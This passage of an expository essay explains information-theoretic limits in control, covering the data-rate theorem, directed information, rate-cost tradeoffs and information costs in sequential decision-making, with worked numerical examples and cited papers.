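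The essay's main example is a game. A computer draws five random bits, and a player who may see some of them enters a string of five. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros, and otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player copies the bits seen and enters 1 for the rest:

| Bits seen | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
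| 5 | 0 |

The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the total reduction, not the gain from each further bit. A blind guess can at most merge the guessed string with the string of zeros, so Δ is one bit. This maximum occurs when the computer draws only these two strings, with equal probability. A player who removes all five bits of entropy must therefore have at least four bits of information, and in fact has five.

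The inference fails completely if one available action is an off switch that puts the system in the same state whatever happened before. Δ is then at least as large as the entropy of any starting state, so the bound implies nothing about the controller's information, even if the controller never uses the switch.

Mutual information is also not a model in the ordinary sense. According to the essay, it is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. For example, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of mutual information with the computer's string and never changes the output.

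### The data-rate theorem

Suppose that a deviation x doubles at each step:

x′ = 2x + u + w,

where u is the control action and w is a disturbance that can be anywhere in an interval of width 1. An observer sees x and sends the controller a message. If the controller already knows that x lies in an interval of width L, a message of r bits can divide this interval into 2ʳ parts and name the one that contains x. The system then doubles the width of that part, the control action shifts it without shrinking it, and the disturbance adds 1. The new width is

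L′ = 2L/2ʳ + 1.

With one bit per step, the width grows by 1 at every step without limit. With two bits, it settles at 2. The observer can also send one bit on each of nine steps and two bits on the tenth, an average of 1.1 bits per step. The width then rises from 11 to 20 over the nine steps and falls back to 11 on the tenth. Similar schedules keep the width bounded at any average rate above one bit per step, but no schedule does so at one bit or less.

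A system with several dimensions can have a different growth factor in each direction, given by the size of an eigenvalue λᵢ of the matrix that describes it. The data-rate theorem is that the controller can keep the state bounded only if the rate exceeds

Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum includes only the factors above 1. For growth factors of 3, 2 and 0.5, this is log₂ 3 + 1, or 2.58 bits per step. The third direction adds nothing because deviations in it shrink by themselves.

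According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016), the first such results covered one-dimensional systems with bounded disturbances. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter extended them to several dimensions. Girish Nair and Robin Evans then showed that the same rate is the threshold for keeping the average squared deviation bounded when disturbances can be arbitrarily large. No fixed division of the line into finitely many parts is enough in that case, because a disturbance will eventually push the state far outside the range the division covers. The observer and controller have to widen the parts when the state is far from its target and narrow them when it returns.

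*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum number of different messages needed when that number is the same at every step. For a growth factor a, the minimum is the whole part of a, plus one. A system that doubles at each step needs three possible messages, while one that grows by a factor of 1.9 needs two.

#### Unreliable links and nonlinear systems

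If a link loses messages, its average number of bits is not enough to settle whether control is possible. Suppose a link shows the controller of the doubling system the exact state, but fails with probability p at each step. Let V be the variance of the controller's error before a message. The error vanishes if the message arrives. Otherwise it doubles, which multiplies its variance by 4. If the disturbance has variance 1, the next variance is

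V′ = 4pV + 1.

The average squared deviation settles at a finite value only if p is below ¼, so a link that fails 30 per cent of the time cannot keep it bounded, however many bits the link carries when it works. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore compares the sum in the data-rate theorem with the link's anytime capacity, which is the rate it can sustain while the probability of error about old messages falls fast enough to offset the system's growth.

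In a nonlinear system, the growth factor can vary with the state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that, in noise-free systems, the rate needed to hold the state at an equilibrium depends only on the growth factors near it. Returning the state to the equilibrium from any starting point is a fundamentally different problem, although in linear systems similar methods handle both.

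Touchette and Lloyd simulated the control of a chaotic system, the logistic map x′ = rx(1 − x), near an unstable equilibrium. For r = 3.7825, small uncertainties grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of information each step. Their bound implies that the range in which it holds the state must be at least 1.5 times as wide as the sensor's resolution. The simulated ranges were only slightly wider than this when the sensor rounded its readings, but the controller was clearly further from the limit when the sensor had normally distributed noise.

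### Directed information

Mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of actions can greatly overstate how much a controller observes. Suppose an operator sets a dial each day by tossing a coin, and the machine moves to the dial's position the next day. The operator never looks at the machine, so all the mutual information comes from the effect of the actions on the states. After n days, it amounts to n − 1 bits, because the machine's positions reveal every toss except the last.

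Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only what each action reveals about the states up to that time, given the earlier actions:

I(Xⁿ → Uⁿ) = Σₜ I(X₁, …, Xₜ; Uₜ | U₁, …, Uₜ₋₁).

For the operator with the coin, every term is zero. If the actions have no effect on later states, directed and mutual information are equal.

Directed information is also a lower limit on the number of bits that an observer must send. The controller's actions depend on the states only through the messages, so the directed information from states to actions cannot exceed the entropy of the messages. If the controller must recognise where each message ends, the average total length is at least this entropy. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina, 2026) uses this argument for systems of any kind. Scientists in many fields already use a related quantity,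 transfer entropy, to measure causal influence, which *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) gives as a second reason for using directed information.

### How the rate limits performance

The data-rate theorem shows only whether control is possible. To find how good control can be, we return to the doubling system, now with normal disturbances of variance 1. We measure performance by the average of x², where lower is better, with no penalty for the control action.

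Suppose that after each message the controller's estimate of x has an error variance of D. Its best action is minus twice the estimate. The next state is then twice the error plus the new disturbance, so the cost is

4D + 1.

This is also the variance of the controller's uncertainty before the next message, which must bring it back down to D. As the last section showed, reducing the variance of a normal variable from σ² to D takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. The rate is therefore at least

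½ log₂((4D + 1)/D) = ½ log₂(4 + 1/D).

Choosing different values of D gives the rate-cost curve:

| Error variance D | Cost | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.025 | 1.1 | 2.73 |

No controller can bring the cost down to 1 at a finite rate, because that would require exact knowledge of the state. As the rate falls towards one bit, the cost grows without limit, in agreement with the data-rate theorem. Raising the rate from 1.16 to 1.5 bits lowers the cost by 3 units, but raising it beyond 2.73 bits can lower the cost by at most another 0.1. For a system that halves its deviation at each step, the required rate falls to zero at a cost of 1.33, which is the cost without control.

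Kostina and Hassibi proved a general version of this formula. It gives the exact minimum of directed information for one-dimensional systems with normal disturbances, and a lower bound for systems with several dimensions or other kinds of disturbance. A real code needs somewhat more bits. Their scheme sends only the difference between the state and the controller's prediction of it, rounded to a grid, with shorter messages for more likely values. In the example they plot, its rate stays within about 0.7 bits of the bound, and the gap shrinks as the control cost falls.

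The calculation could treat estimation and control separately, as in the Kalman filter example. When control also has quadratic costs, a linear policy still minimises directed information. This policy consists of a noisy sensor designed for the task, a Kalman filter, and a controller that treats the filter's estimate as the true state.

#### A bound for nonlinear control

Without this separation, little was known until recently about the rate needed for a given cost. Atay and colleagues proved that directed information comes close to determining it in nonlinear systems too. Let F be the smallest directed information per step that allows a given average cost over n steps. The smallest achievable average message length is at least F and at most

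F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n.

At each step, the proof uses the shared random list of candidate actions from the last section. It then shows that two fixed lists can replace the shared randomness, with the observer choosing between them by one biased coin toss before the first step. This toss adds at most one bit to the whole run, which accounts for the term 1/n.

If F is 100 bits, a long run needs at most 108.7 bits per step, so the bounds are close. If F is 1.16 bits, as for the doubling system at a cost of 5, the upper bound is 5.35 bits, which is much less useful. Another coding method needs at most about 2.9 bits in that case. The theorem does not provide a practical code.

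Atay and colleagues numerically compared 50 copies of a linear system with 50 copies of a nonlinear system whose next state depends on the square of its current state. The nonlinear system needed more directed information at every control cost they plotted. They could compute only four steps with small sets of states and actions, because the number of possible histories grows so fast.

### Relevant information

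Daniel Polani and co-authors defined relevant information as the least mutual information between state and action of any optimal policy. If several actions are optimal in a state, the policy can choose among them in whatever way reveals least about the state. Relevant information is the rate-distortion function from the last section at zero loss, where the loss from an action includes its effect on all later payoffs.

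Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid wants to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible, and is equally likely to be in any of the other eight squares. Identifying its square would take three bits.

If the goal is in the top right corner, the agent must go up from the two squares below it and right from the two squares to its left. From the remaining four squares, both moves are equally good. A policy that tosses a coin there goes up and right equally often overall, so its actions have an entropy of 1 bit. The coin accounts for half of this entropy, which leaves ½ bit of relevant information. A policy that always goes up from those four squares reaches the goal just as fast, but its actions have 0.81 bits of mutual information with the state.

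If the goal is in the centre, each of the four squares next to it requires a different move, and each corner allows two. The actions now have an entropy of 2 bits, and the coin again accounts for ½ bit of that on average. The relevant information is 1.5 bits, three times as much as before, although the grid and the possible moves are the same.

This measure assumes that the agent responds only to its current square. An agent that always starts in the bottom left corner and remembers its moves can reach the top right corner without looking, by moving right twice and then up twice. Its directed information is zero, because each action follows from the earlier ones. Yet the mutual information between its square and its action is one bit per move.

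### Information over the whole future

Naftali Tishby and Polani extended the one-step trade-off in 2011 to everything the agent will do later. They weigh the future payoff against the information needed to specify all future actions, which they call information-to-go. Let r(a) be the overall frequency of action a, and let λ be the price of information. If one counts only the information in the actions, the best attainable payoff minus the cost of information from state s onwards satisfies

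V(s) = λ ln Σₐ r(a) exp([u(a, s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/λ),

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. This is the formula λ ln Z(s) from the last section, with the value of the next state added to the immediate payoff. Tishby and Polani's full measure also counts the information in the environment's responses.

For fixed frequencies, one can solve this equation by working backwards from the end. The solution gives a policy, which gives new frequencies, and the two steps repeat, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. But here the policy also determines how often the agent visits each state, and the procedure can converge to the wrong solution.

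For example, suppose an agent can reach its destination by either of two streets, each four moves long. One needs only moves to the right and the other only moves up, and once in a street the agent has to follow it to the end. Let the first street pay λ more. If ρ is the current ratio of the frequency of right to that of up, the next round of the procedure gives the ratio

e ρ⁴.

The fourth power appears because the agent incurs the information penalty for the same unusual action four times. If the starting frequency of right is below about 0.42, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the agent ends up always taking the worse street. With a single move, the new ratio would be eρ, and the procedure would find the better action from any positive starting frequency.

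The cause is a lack of convexity. Always going right requires no information about the state, and neither does always going up. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between these two policies has to choose its later moves according to which street it is on, which takes 0.75 bits per move. *Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets* (Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu, 2021) reports that a lack of convexity also affects a similar algorithm for minimising directed information.

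### Choosing what to observe

Hibbard and colleagues let the agent design its sensor as well as its actions. At each step, the agent has a probability b for each state, chooses an experiment, sees the signal and then acts. It pays β per bit for the mutual information between signal and state, in addition to the costs of its actions. If p is the posterior after the signal, the smallest attainable total cost satisfies

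V(b) = min [β I + E W(p)] and W(p) = minₐ [Σₛ p(s) c(s, a) + γ V(b′)],

where the first minimum is over experiments, c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, b′ gives the probabilities of the states after the action, and γ discounts later costs.

The experiment may depend on b, so the agent can look more closely when it is unsure. Suppose an operator guesses each morning whether a machine is fine. A correct guess has a payoff of 1, and information costs 0.5 per bit. As the last section showed, information is worth buying for a single guess only if the chance that the machine is fine lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A new machine is certainly fine, and each night a working one breaks down with probability 0.1. The chance that it is fine is 0.90 on the first morning, 0.81 on the second and 0.73 on the third, so an operator who considers only the current guess first checks on the third morning.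 The term V(b′) adds the value of today's observation for later guesses.

Solving the equations exactly would mean calculating V for every possible b. Hibbard and colleagues instead allow only experiments that keep the agent's probabilities within a finite set. Choosing an experiment then means choosing how often each posterior in the set occurs, so that the posteriors, weighted by these frequencies, average to b. For a given b, both the information cost and the expected later cost are linear in the frequencies, so each update is a linear programme. Under an assumption about the form of V, they prove that the results approach the exact values as the set becomes denser.

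An agent can also learn what to observe while it acts. In their example of an animal that meets predators and prey, Peng and colleagues used a neural network as the perceptual stage and adjusted the network and the choice of action together after each encounter. After about 50,000 encounters, the system matched the trade-off found by solving the equations directly. The method avoids evaluating every combination of state and action at each update, but it can stop at a local optimum.
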